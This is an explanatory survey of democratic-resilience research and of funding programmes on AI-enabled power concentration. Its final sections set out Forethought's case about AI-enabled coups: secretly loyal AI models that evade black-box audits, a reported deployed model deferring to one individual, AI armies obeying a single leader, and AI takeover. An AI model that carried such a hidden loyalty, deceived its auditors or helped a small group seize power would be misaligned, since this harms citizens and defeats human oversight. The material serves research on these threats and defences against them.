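# Democratic Resilience as a Research Area and Cause Within AI Safety

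## What democratic resilience means

Democratic resilience is the ability of a democracy to withstand threats to its democratic character, or to recover after losing some or all of it. The threats may come from outside, such as a war or an economic shock, or from inside, such as an elected government weakening the courts and the press. Political scientists have studied the subject under this name mainly since about 2021. More recently, some people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence have taken it up, because advanced AI might let a few people take or keep power without the consent of everyone else. They often use the term more loosely than political scientists do.

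The term "resilience" comes from materials physics, where it describes a material's ability to return to its original state after being deformed. *What is democratic resilience?* (Merkel, 2025) treats the study of resilience as the fifth phase of research on how political regimes change. After 1945, scholars asked why the young democracies of the interwar years had collapsed. From the 1970s they studied transitions to democracy, and later how new democracies consolidate. The fourth phase examined backsliding, a substantial decline in how democratic a country is, which Merkel says became a worldwide trend around 2008. Resilience researchers look at the same events and ask why some democracies avoid decline or recover from it.

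### Two definitions

*Resilience of democracies* (Merkel and Lührmann, 2021) defines resilience as the ability of a democratic system, including its institutions, politicians and citizens, to prevent or react to challenges, stresses and assaults. Much of the later work starts from this definition. A democracy can withstand the pressure without changing, adapt internally, or recover, in each case without giving up its democratic core. Merkel and Lührmann look for resilience on four levels: the political community (roughly, whether people feel they belong to the same polity), institutions, political actors such as parties, and citizens. They expect a democracy to be less vulnerable the more resilient it is on all four.

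Adaptation is the least obvious of these reactions. A country that rewrites its election law after a crisis may be as resilient as one that changes nothing, provided it remains a democracy.

Any such definition risks circularity. If a democracy's survival is the evidence of its resilience, then resilience cannot also explain the survival. *Democratic Resilience in the Twenty-First Century* (Croissant and Lott, 2024) deals with this by separating resilience as performance from resilience as capacity. Performance is whether the country kept its level of democracy, declined but stayed democratic, or lost democracy and regained it. Capacity is what the country could already draw on beforehand. The paper's definition is also narrower, since it requires a democracy to cope without violence and through democratic participation, which excludes a government that defeats its challengers by force.

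To measure capacity, Croissant and Lott combine nine indicators into four scores between 0 and 1. The scores cover institutions (I), political parties (P), civil society and civic culture (S), and the political community (C), the last of which they take from surveys of political trust and confidence in democracy. They then combine the four scores in two ways and take the mean:

- additive index: A = (I + P + S + C) / 4
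- multiplicative index: M = I × P × S × C
- resilience capacity: ½A + ½M

The additive index lets strength in one dimension make up for weakness in another, but the multiplicative index does not, because a score near zero on any dimension makes the whole product small. A hypothetical country that scores 0.8 on three dimensions and 0.2 on the fourth has a capacity of about 0.38, compared with 0.41 for a country with the same average that scores 0.65 on all four. The formula therefore penalises a single weak dimension, but not heavily.

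Croissant and Lott tested the index on 94 democracies since 2000. At a capacity of 0.2, they estimate that the chance of backsliding beginning in a given year is about 5 percent, with a wide margin of error (roughly 2 to 22 percent). At 0.6, Finland's level in the 2010s, the estimate is 0.2 percent. Among democracies already backsliding, the estimated yearly chance of breakdown falls from 6.2 percent at a capacity of 0.2 to 0.02 percent at 0.4. They found no relationship between capacity and recovery, but they had too few cases for a proper statistical test and call the whole study exploratory. The positive results also call for some caution, because one of the nine indicators is a country's accumulated past score on the same democracy index they use to detect backsliding. The model is therefore partly predicting later scores from earlier ones.

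### Onset, breakdown and recovery

The performance side is now the more widely used half of the concept, and it comes in three forms. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) introduced two of them. Onset resilience means avoiding backsliding altogether. Breakdown resilience means remaining a democracy after backsliding has begun. Later authors added recovery resilience, a return to democracy soon after a breakdown, also called a "bounce-back" or "U-turn". Breakdown here means that a country stops meeting the minimum standard for a democracy and becomes an autocracy, quite possibly one that still holds elections.

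Figures from the V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) Institute at the University of Gothenburg provide a worked example. V-Dem scores the world's countries every year and calls backsliding "autocratization". In a January 2025 policy brief, it counts 99 episodes of backsliding that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Of these, 64 fall between 1994 and 2023, across 54 countries. At the end of 2023, 15 of the 64 were still under way in countries that remained democracies, so their outcome was open. The other 49 had finished.

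The brief exists in two versions. The fuller text, from V-Dem, gives 41 breakdowns out of the 49 cases (84 percent), while the shorter text, Nord and Lindberg (2025), gives 40 (82 percent). Both give eight surviving democracies, which adds up to 49 only with 41 breakdowns, so the fuller text is better to use.

| Outcome, episodes of 1994–2023 | Number | Share of the 49 finished episodes | Share of all 64 episodes |
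|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy broke down | 41 | 84% | 64% |
| Broke down and later recovered (part of the 41) | about 22 | 45% | 34% |
| Democracy survived | 8 | 16% | 12.5% |
| Outcome still open | 15 | n/a | 23% |

The figures behind the recovery row are inconsistent. Both versions of the brief put recoveries at 54 percent of all breakdowns, which would be 22 of 41, and at 42 percent of all episodes, which would be 27 of 64. The shorter version adds that democracy survived in 22 percent of all episodes since 1994, which would be 14 cases rather than eight. The three percentages fit together if the 64 episodes consist of 50 breakdowns, 27 of them followed by recovery, and 14 survivals. They therefore probably come from a count that assigned the unfinished episodes to one outcome or another, and a note in the brief warns that the many ongoing episodes make the recent period uncertain. The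 cleanest figures are therefore that 84 percent of finished episodes ended in breakdown and 54 percent of breakdowns were followed by recovery.

The two rates together are less bleak than the first alone. Eight democracies survived and about 22 fell and came back, so roughly three in five of the finished episodes ended with democracy intact or restored. Some of the remaining cases have had little time to recover, since V-Dem counts 13 countries where democracy had broken down and the decline was still going on in 2023. Most recoveries were quick, and on average the decline reversed within about five years of its start.

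Onset resilience is the commonest outcome of all, and easy to overlook because nothing happens. According to V-Dem, 54 percent of democracies have not backslid since 1994, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland among them. (That this is the same number as the recovery rate is a coincidence.)

Definitions of recovery vary. V-Dem's brief counts a recovery as a U-turn only if it follows a breakdown, while Croissant and Lott count any turnaround that closely follows a decline, whether or not the country stopped being a democracy in between. For example, V-Dem lists Brazil as a case of breakdown resilience, but Croissant and Lott count its decline and recovery between 2016 and 2023 as a turnaround. Of the 33 turnarounds in their data, 19 restored the earlier level of democracy, ten exceeded it, and four stopped substantially short.

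### How researchers measure backsliding

All these counts depend on scores for each country in each year. V-Dem gets the scores from specialists. People who have worked on German elections and parties, for instance, score Germany on those subjects. Typically five or more experts rate each indicator, according to V-Dem. Experts rate whether a national election was free and fair, for example, on a scale from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 4 (only minor and largely unintentional faults). V-Dem then uses a statistical model to correct for some experts being harsher than others, and combines the results into indices that run from 0 to 1. It most often reports the Liberal Democracy Index, which covers the quality of elections, political freedoms, checks on the executive and the rule of law. V-Dem also sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal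 democracies.

Researchers also need a rule for identifying cases of backsliding from yearly scores, and Croissant and Lott describe two in use. Under the change-over-time or "delta" approach, the researcher fixes a window of years and a threshold, and counts any country whose score fell by more than the threshold within the window. A one-year window with a low threshold picks up noise, a one-year window with a high threshold misses slow declines, and a long window with a low threshold finds backsliding almost everywhere. Under the episode approach, the researcher looks for a run of connected years in which the score keeps falling until the total loss is substantial. Each episode has a start, an end and an outcome, which allows researchers to identify onset, breakdown and recovery. V-Dem's 64 episodes are defined this way.

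Whether a democracy has broken down depends on where one draws the line between democracy and autocracy. V-Dem and Merkel agree about most of what happened in Hungary under Viktor Orbán, but they classify the country differently. V-Dem calls it an electoral autocracy, which counts as a breakdown. Merkel describes it as an illiberal, defective democracy that did not simply become an authoritarian regime.

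### The dispute over expert coding

The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) compares expert scores with more objective data, such as election results, and with event data, which record individual acts of erosion and resistance. Expert scores have more potential for bias. Objective data may miss what is hard to count, and event data are hard to combine into comparisons between countries.

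In 2024, Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* challenged the studies reporting a global decline in democracy, which rest largely on expert judgement. Little and Meng looked for the decline in indicators that need little judgement, and mostly did not find it. Ruling parties had lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s. Winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, shrunk. Of 234 leaders who reached a term limit between 2000 and 2018, 60 tried to evade it and 34 succeeded, with no clear trend over the period. The evidence on the press was mixed, since governments jailed more journalists from about 2000 while killings of journalists fell from about 2008.

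Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap. Leaders may have turned to subtler methods that do not show up in objective data. Or experts may all have started scoring more harshly because they read more news about backsliding, which V-Dem's statistical model cannot correct for because it assumes that each expert's standards stay constant over time. Little and Meng think the second explanation accounts for at least part of the gap, but they do not claim to have ruled out a real decline, and they accept that some countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, have backslid.

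Little and Meng reason that leaders ban parties and capture the media to stay in office, so widespread backsliding should show up as incumbents losing less often. This is a fair test for the later stages of backsliding but a weaker one for the early stages, when a government may have curbed the courts and still lose the next election, as happened in Poland in 2023. Little and Meng themselves note that many of their indicators set a low bar, such as whether more than one party may compete.

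V-Dem's researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They tested whether their experts had grown systematically more pessimistic in recent years and found no evidence of it. They also argued that supposedly objective indicators involve many hidden judgements. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* takes a middle route by mapping observable indicators onto expert scores, and finds that the average level of democracy has not changed or, at most, has declined modestly. By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed on most of the facts. In *What We Do and Do Not Know About Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng write that the remaining disagreement is about what causes the gap between the two kinds of data, and accept that both explanations may be partly true.

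A separate objection is that the fear of a global slide into autocracy is out of proportion. Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, showed that the share of countries that are democracies remained close to an all-time high. By his analysis, the recent rate of deterioration was not historically unusual. Many of the democracies that arose in the late twentieth century were poor and new, and such democracies have always failed more often. Treisman accepts that some countries have backslid, and his argument does not depend on distrusting the experts.

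### V-Dem's picture in 2026

V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The number of democracies was 36 fifty years ago and peaked at 95 in 2016, so by a simple count of countries Treisman's description still roughly holds. Twenty-one countries are so close to the border between the two categories that the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

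The trend looks worse when one measures the quality of democracy, or counts people instead of countries. Liberal democracies fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025, and V-Dem now classifies 44 countries as backsliding and 18 as becoming more democratic. The average country's score is back to its 1995 level, 10 percent below its peak. Weighted by population, the average is back to its 1978 level, 30 percent below its peak. Nord and colleagues prefer the weighted average, arguing that gains in the Seychelles do not make up for losses in India. Little and Meng prefer the unweighted average because it is the norm in political science, and found that weighted trends depend heavily on how one codes the largest countries.

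The most contested judgement is about the United States, which V-Dem no longer rates as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. Nord and colleagues estimate that the country's level of democracy has fallen back to that of 1965. They report that the score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025 alone, while the electoral scores held steady. V-Dem still classes the country as an electoral democracy, so the decline counts as an onset rather than a breakdown in the terms used above.

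Only fourteen months earlier, V-Dem's January 2025 brief had listed the United States beside Brazil and Poland as a recent example of breakdown resilience. The two statements are compatible, since the brief's data ended in 2023 and described an earlier episode. Breakdown resilience describes how a country performed in one episode, and the country can begin to backslide again soon afterwards.

Other raters have also lowered their ratings of the United States, though they disagree on how far and since when. Pew Research Center reports that the Economist Intelligence Unit has classed it as a "flawed democracy" since 2016 and gave it its lowest score yet in 2025. The Polity Project, which Pew also covers, rated it below the threshold for a democracy as early as 2020, when V-Dem still rated it a liberal democracy. Treisman estimated in 2023 that the country was extremely unlikely to revert fully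 to autocracy, given its wealth and long democratic history. V-Dem does not claim that such a reversion has happened. As for recovery, Kaufman, in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, thinks it more likely that American democracy would emerge from the Trump presidency significantly weaker.

### Terms from the AI side

AI safety studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through faults in the systems or through what people do with them. AI governance means the laws, company policies, standards and institutions that steer how AI is built and used. A cause area is a problem that a philanthropic or research community chooses to direct money and careers toward, usually by asking how large, neglected and tractable it is (how much further work could achieve).

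## Who works on it and what their programmes cover

Few organisations in this area call their subject democratic resilience. AI safety groups mostly write about "extreme power concentration", in which a very small group makes all the important decisions about the future. Democracy organisations care more about how elections, legislatures, journalism and public debate work now, and they see AI as a new threat to these or a new tool for improving them. The topics overlap enough that one person could reasonably apply to both kinds of programme, but the funders look for different things.

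### Programmes from the AI safety side

Much of the AI safety work on this subject draws on research by Forethought, a small nonprofit that studies how the world should handle AI systems more capable than people. One of the more than 20 papers it published in its first year argues that a small group could carry out an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI systems do work that would once have needed many human supporters. Stefan Torges, Forethought's head of strategic initiatives, now works on policy proposals against such coups, on protecting AI systems from tampering, and on audits for secret loyalties (hidden dispositions built into an AI system to serve one person or group).

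Forethought used its *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed on February 1, 2026, to look for people to support with contracts, seed funding, introductions to funders or help setting up a project. It listed "democratic backsliding and resilience" among the useful kinds of expertise, along with national security, information security, AI auditing and antitrust.

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* is the most detailed account of what an AI safety funder wants from this field. The call closed on July 2, 2026. Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year, lasting 6 to 18 months. It also offered separate career funding, usually for about three months, to people moving into the area. Longview thinks hard-to-reverse steps toward extreme power concentration could plausibly happen within five years, so it prefers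 projects that produce something useful within months.

Longview lists twelve priority areas: foundational research, monitoring of governments and AI companies, secret loyalties, company policies, AI systems that follow the law, oversight of AI in government, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, the economic effects of automation, AI tools for citizens, computing capacity in democracies, and training more people for the field. Its examples include developers lodging a digital fingerprint of a model with an independent registry, so that others can check whether anyone has altered it, and rules requiring government agencies to keep the logs of their AI agents as official records. Longview warns that states could use the methods for detecting secret loyalties to control how companies train AI, and it requires applicants to take this risk into account.

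Longview does not accept proposals that are partisan or aimed at influencing elections, though research on regulation and educational work with policymakers are eligible. The exclusion appears in the call and in *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, a launch post by one of its programme officers. Longview gives no reason for it, but US law bars charities of its type from taking part in election campaigns, and Longview warns that work in this area could become politicised. Elected governments are themselves a source of backsliding, and voters can remove them, as they did in Poland in 2023, but anyone who wants to defend democracy through elections needs another funder.

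An earlier round of grants came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute set review dates in July and October 2024 for *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* and went on to fund 13 projects. It expected to give between $1 million and $4 million in total, so the average grant was at most about $308,000. People often describe this as a $4 million programme, though that figure was the upper limit.

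The Future of Life Institute also took a broader view of the problem than Longview. Its call covers governments that use AI for surveillance, companies that become more powerful than elected governments, and AI systems that take power for themselves. The funded projects are correspondingly varied:

- The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* is investigating how AI developers gain political influence, and the newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup are tracking their lobbying and campaign contributions.
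- Formation Research is forecasting how likely it is that a particular distribution of power becomes permanent.
- The Institute for Security and Technology is working out when US agencies should weigh national security in antitrust cases about AI.
- Mila, a research institute, is simulating social settings to test defences against AI manipulation, for instance in social media discussion before an election.
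- One team is building an index of how AI enables power concentration under different types of government, and another is reviewing the law on AI-enabled mass surveillance.

The institute discouraged projects that reinforce existing checks on concentrated power without addressing what AI changes. Longview, by contrast, accepts defences that are not specific to AI, provided they would work against AI-enabled concentration of power.

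A third funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, addresses the subject less directly. According to its *Freedom and Fairness Tracks General Information* (2026), the Fund added two special grant tracks in 2024 for work on freedom and fairness, which it considers crucial to humanity's survival in the age of AI. The Fairness track had a budget of $2 million to $4 million in each of 2025 and 2026. The Fund lists the further concentration of wealth and power among the track's concerns, but it asks applicants how AI could empower the disempowered, which is a much broader brief than preventing a coup.

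### The CORDA fellowship

CORDA is a student group whose fellowship combines the two approaches. *CORDA Democracy Preservation Fellowship open until Monday, 30.03* announces an eight-week, part-time programme with prizes for outstanding projects and an application deadline of March 30, 2026. Its four listed topics are preventing AI-enabled coups, national and global AI safety policy, protection for AI whistleblowers, and deliberation as a way to reduce polarisation. Deliberation here means structured discussion in which citizens hear evidence and each other's views before they judge a question.

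*CORDA Democracy Fellowship*, a listing on the Effective Altruism website, adds that the programme is unpaid, requires at least 8 to 10 hours a week, and is open to students, recent graduates and professionals, with no particular credentials required. The listing carries a notice that AI generated its text. The minimum commitment is therefore 64 to 80 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work, which is enough for a pilot project or a policy memo but not for much original research.

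Snell, Mohamed and colleagues published a pilot index under the CORDA name, though they do not say whether it came out of the fellowship. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding* scores 27 countries by how vulnerable they are to backsliding that AI makes worse. They identify five drivers: economic inequality, a degraded information environment, splits among elites, weak state capacity and polarisation. They measure these with 29 indicators specific to AI and 88 general indicators of democratic health, put the indicators on a common scale and average them. Scores run from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark, with higher scores meaning less vulnerability.

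Snell and colleagues report that the ten highest scorers are all liberal democracies. This follows largely from the design, since three quarters of the indicators measure the general health of a democracy. The team included them so that authoritarian states would score worse at any given level of AI. The ranking also depends on how one combines the drivers. New Zealand ranks tenth with an ordinary average and nineteenth with a geometric one, which penalises its weak polarisation score more. Croissant and Lott faced the same choice with their index of resilience capacity, and averaged an additive and a multiplicative version.

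A more important gap for the fellowship's purposes is that the index does not yet cover the use of AI inside the executive branch, where AI systems could replace officials who might otherwise object to an order. A country could therefore score well and still be exposed to the coups that CORDA lists among its topics. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this gap and want to fill it, but they say such scenarios are hard to turn into indicators.

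### Programmes from the democracy side

Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort* consists of ten projects, chosen from 1,073 applications in 114 countries. Over 12 months the teams receive coaching, expert advice and peer mentoring. Mozilla hypothesises that AI could strengthen democracy if people built it differently, and that human judgement has to stay at the centre. Of the applications, 44 percent dealt with institutional trust and accountability, 29 percent with the integrity of information and 28 percent with civic space. Applicants' most common ideas included fact-checking tools, legislation trackers and platforms for finding consensus. Mozilla also promised funding in an earlier announcement, but did not say how much.

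The AI & Democracy Foundation focuses on representative deliberation, best known in the form of citizens' assemblies. It argues that politicians and companies have poor incentives to make urgent decisions about AI in the public interest, partly because doing so may mean giving up power. It thinks citizens' assemblies have better incentives and can complement elected bodies. The foundation's team of 11 develops deliberative processes and tries to persuade governments and companies to adopt them.

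In *For funders*, the AI & Democracy Foundation also offers to advise philanthropists. It maintains a map of unsolved problems in democratic decision-making, works with DemocracyNext to run a network on deliberation technology, and has a framework called Democracy Levels for judging how democratic a decision process is. Of the democracy organisations here, it is the closest to AI safety, since it names "immense power concentration" among the results it fears from AI.

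Larger sums are available for work on the harms AI is already causing. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists several $500,000 awards, including one to the Center for Democracy and Technology for work on civil rights and civil liberties, and one to the Distributed AI Research Institute for connecting researchers who work with communities.

The School for Moral Ambition, a nonprofit that moves skilled professionals into work on social problems, is planning a Democratic Resilience Fellowship, which one of its staff describes in *You've Heard of the Authoritarian Playbook. It's Time We Got Our Own*. Of all the programmes, its name is closest to that of this research area, but it has no AI component. It will pay fellows to work inside European civil society organisations, with the first cohort starting in September 2027. Power for Democracies,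 a research institution, is helping the School choose the countries, tactics and host organisations. The School decided against citizens' assemblies for now because nobody has evaluated them in a way that allows comparison with other methods. The AI & Democracy Foundation has made those assemblies its main work, so there is disagreement among democracy organisations too.

### Similar words for different problems

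| Programme | Type | Money or places | Main topics | Starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Research; support for individuals | Case by case | AI-enabled coups, secret loyalties | Catastrophic AI risk |
| Longview Philanthropy | Grants, career funding | Typically $100,000–$2M a year per grant | Twelve areas, including surveillance and oversight of government AI | Catastrophic AI risk |
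| Future of Life Institute | Grants | Up to $4M; 13 projects | Company influence, lock-in, surveillance, manipulation | Catastrophic AI risk |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, Fairness track | Grants | $2–4M in 2026 | AI that empowers the disempowered | Catastrophic AI risk |
| *CORDA Democracy Fellowship* | Eight-week fellowship | Unpaid; prizes | Coups, AI policy, whistleblowers, deliberation | Both |
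| Mozilla Foundation | 12-month incubator | Ten projects | Accountability, information, civic space | Democratic practice |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | Nonprofit; advice to funders | Team of 11 | Citizens' assemblies | Democratic practice |
| Humanity AI | Grants | More than $18M | Civil rights, labour, public accountability | Democratic practice |
| The School for Moral Ambition | Paid fellowship | First cohort in September 2027 | European civil society | Democratic practice |

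The programmes share several topics: concentrated power, oversight of governments and companies, manipulation of public debate, whistleblowing and deliberation. But they often use the same words for different things. Longview uses "concentrated power" to mean control over everyone else that could last for generations. The Packard Foundation's *AI x Democracy* (2026), a report on the emerging field, includes a section on market concentration and political power, alongside unemployment and inequality. Market concentration is a familiar problem in competition law, and it already exists.

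Deliberation has at least three purposes in these programmes. CORDA wants it to reduce polarisation, the AI & Democracy Foundation wants citizens to take part in major decisions, including those about AI, and Longview wants AI tools that help people deliberate. On whistleblowing, CORDA is concerned with protecting people who report wrongdoing, while Longview's call includes designs for government AI systems that would themselves report illegal requests.

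The programmes differ in how much their rationale depends on AI continuing to improve. The School for Moral Ambition's does not depend on it, and Mozilla's depends on it only a little, because its teams are building tools with existing technology. Longview's depends on it heavily. Longview tells applicants not to fixate on the AI of mid-2026 and to consider systems that outperform the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. It also asks them to focus on AI-enabled power concentration rather than "adjacent issues", which it says include existing inequalities and AI safety.

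### The size of the field

The usual figures for the size of the field cover only work on AI-enabled power concentration. In its profile *Extreme power concentration*, the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people at a handful of organisations work on the subject, with fewer doing so full-time. As of September 2025, it knew of only one public grant round on the subject, worth $4 million, but said more money was available privately. The sum matches the Future of Life Institute's programme. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's special tracks already existed by then, so this was not the only round if those are counted.

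*Extreme power concentration: A map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a member of EuroSafeAI, gives a later estimate of "perhaps a dozen people" working full-time. It was written after Longview had opened its call. The two estimates are compatible because the larger one includes part-time work. Neither is based on a published count, and the two sources list different organisations. The LessWrong post mentions Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI. 80,000 Hours lists Forethought, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, the Institute for Law & AI, the Future of Life Institute and the separate Future of Life Foundation. It includes some of these only because they have worked on the problem before or are interested in it.

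The organisations in this field are also closely connected. Rose Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours profile and co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups with two others. Readers of the profile can offer to help through a form that Forethought runs. Forethought says its research was one of the main influences on 80,000 Hours' ranking of the world's problems, which places extreme power concentration second. The two organisations' agreement that the problem is important is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

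Funding has grown since September 2025, but the size of the increase is not yet known. The additions are Forethought's offer of support, a further Fairness track in 2026 and Longview's call. Longview has given no total budget for its call, and the call's page lists no grantees. One grant at the top of Longview's usual range, $2 million a year for 18 months, would total $3 million, three quarters of the Future of Life Institute's maximum for all 13 of its projects.

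## The case for preventing a small group from seizing power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make the fullest argument for this work in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that an AI-enabled coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that a single person might be able to carry it out. They think the people most likely to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies or government projects that build the most capable AI.

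### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry out orders, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and all of them can refuse. Davidson and colleagues regard people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history, and they argue that AI could remove it.

Coups take two main forms. In a military coup, officers take power by force or the threat of force. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office removes the checks on his power until none are left, which is the end point of democratic backsliding. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Davidson gives Venezuela as the clearest case of an executive coup. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

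Military coups are rare in mature democracies. Davidson explains this by drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight each other, so in a crisis they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters try to make their victory look settled, for instance by capturing a radio station and announcing that they have won. If nobody contradicts them, a minority of the forces can prevail. Where soldiers expect one another to defend the constitution, they do not believe such an announcement.

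Someone plotting a coup with an automated army would not have to convince soldiers. Davidson thinks 10 percent of the military's AI systems could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. AI could also help a new ruler keep power. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that gave up power because the rest of society would not cooperate, and a ruler with AI workers might not need that cooperation. Much of the argument depends on the claim that rulers could do without people, which Davidson and colleagues support by reasoning about future technology rather than with data.

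### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues call AI systems "singularly loyal" when they openly serve one leader of an institution, such as a president or a chief executive. A president is often the formal head of the armed forces, which gives him a legitimate-sounding reason to demand that military AI obey him. Existing military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. To prevent coups, autonomous systems would sometimes have to refuse an order that a commander insists is legal, and people may be reluctant to trust them with that judgement. A leader's demands would face even less scrutiny in a war or another emergency. Davidson told AXRP that current US law might permit an army of robots that obeys only the president, although he thinks this would go against the Constitution's intent.

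Loyal AI could also speed up backsliding without any robots. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce the law selectively against opponents and watch many more people. The AI systems that replaced officials would neither refuse an order nor report it. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions. They also think a government able to live on taxes from AI companies might become less accountable to its citizens, as often happens in countries rich in natural resources.

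A secretly loyal AI would be much like a human spy inside the institution that uses it. It would most likely serve an executive at a leading AI company, because executives have great power over how the company develops its systems. An army would test AI before relying on it, but the tests could miss a secret loyalty because the developer may understand the technology far better than the testers. They could also fail because the AI that designs the military systems may already have the loyalty long before the army considers buying them.

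In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that the deception developers could then train into AI was basic and easy to discover. But *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that it is already possible to train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download. These loyalties can escape black-box audits, which examine only a system's inputs and outputs. The paper also describes a leading deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

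Neither finding shows that a secret loyalty would survive an audit of a model's internal workings and training data, the kind Davidson and colleagues recommend. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* proposes research on how well existing defences work and whether developers can detect and remove such loyalties.

Exclusive access means that a few people can use far stronger AI than everyone else, for example in hacking or political strategy. This is dangerous even if no army or ministry has deployed AI. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer leading AI projects, partly because costs are rising. They cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The front-runner may also pull further ahead once AI can do AI research, and governments may merge projects to improve security.

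Access could also narrow within each project. Companies will probably keep their most dangerous capabilities from the public and from many of their own staff, but a chief executive could demand an exemption. If AI replaces a company's human researchers, few people will know what its best systems can do.

The forum post *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos* gives an early example. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the company decides which infrastructure is important enough to protect and whom to trust with capabilities that could cause serious harm. The post accepts that Anthropic is by all accounts behaving responsibly, but objects that a private company is making these choices by its own criteria, without any agreed framework. The example is awkward because Davidson and colleagues themselves recommend giving powerful hacking capabilities first to those who protect critical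 systems, and someone, at present the developer, has to choose who those people are.

Opponents of an AI-assisted power grab may not be able to stop it with AI of their own, although Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, raised the point that powerful AI should help them too. If the group seizing power has exclusive access to the best AI, its opponents have only weaker AI. If the government's AI instead has a singular loyalty to the president, opponents may have equally good AI but cannot install it in the government's robots, and resisting the president's arguably legal orders might itself look like a coup.

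### How the risks combine

One of the report's scenarios involves all three risk factors. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into a single programme, Project Prometheus, under a fictional director, Nathan Reeves. Once the programme has AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He alone can use an AI adviser. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he follows the adviser's suggestion to make all future systems secretly loyal to him.

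No outside organisation can detect this, because the programme is far ahead of everyone else. Soon the military is using drones, tanks and communication networks that are loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Here the AI workforce's open loyalty makes the secret loyalty possible, because no human researchers are left to object. Exclusive access gives Reeves the advice and leaves the auditors unable to check his work. A secret loyalty can also create exclusive access in effect, if the system does its best work only for its hidden master.

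Reeves does not start out wanting to rule the country. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible cases begin with someone seeking a moderate amount of power, and they note that this person may sincerely believe the alternative is catastrophe.

Secret loyalty is one of the report's four military routes to seizing power. An army's AI might instead openly obey one person, an attacker might hack it, or someone might rapidly and secretly build a private force. Only the private force doesn't require the armed forces to have already deployed AI. It is also the most speculative, and Davidson told AXRP that it relies much more heavily than the others on what superintelligent AI could achieve with a small amount of physical infrastructure.

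### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, including weapons development, military control, strategy, public administration, persuasion and hacking. It also assumes that there would be a great deal of this AI. Davidson and colleagues estimate how many AI workers one company could run by 2030, supposing that AI by then uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain:

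- the largest company's computing power: 10⁸ chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 40% utilisation ≈ 10²³ operations per second
- one human brain: 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second
- number of AI workers: 10²³ / 10¹⁷ to 10²³ / 10¹³, or 1 million to 10 billion

The range is very wide because estimates for the brain vary. Davidson and colleagues think the upper end is more plausible, but even the lower end would give one company a million experts working around the clock.

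They wrote in 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers that gave later median dates for human-level AI, between 2047 and 2116 depending on the definition. Their case for acting early requires only that the short timelines be likely enough to prepare for.

Singular and secret loyalties also require governments and armies to deploy AI widely. The report does not assume a single leading AI project, though having only one would make the risk significantly higher. It also does not assume that people can reliably align AI, meaning make it pursue the goals they intend. If they can, a plotter can align it with himself; otherwise, he may stage a coup with AI that only seems loyal and later lose power to it.

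Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many people would try to seize power. Their account of the risk also applies to autocracies, but their safeguards are for democracies. Davidson told AXRP that executive coups are a very large risk in countries such as China and Russia, where the leader starts from a strong position, and that he sometimes feels hopeless about preventing them.

### Why Davidson ranks it close to AI takeover

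AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves, is a central concern of AI safety. Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups second to AI takeover in importance, but thinks additional work on coups is more valuable because far fewer people are working on them.

An AI takeover and an AI-enabled coup follow nearly the same steps. In both, people build AI that is more capable than humans, and that AI takes control of the country. They differ in whether the AI acts for itself or for a small group. Many of the same defences therefore apply to both, such as audits for hidden goals, monitoring of AI systems' behaviour, and security against tampering with their training.

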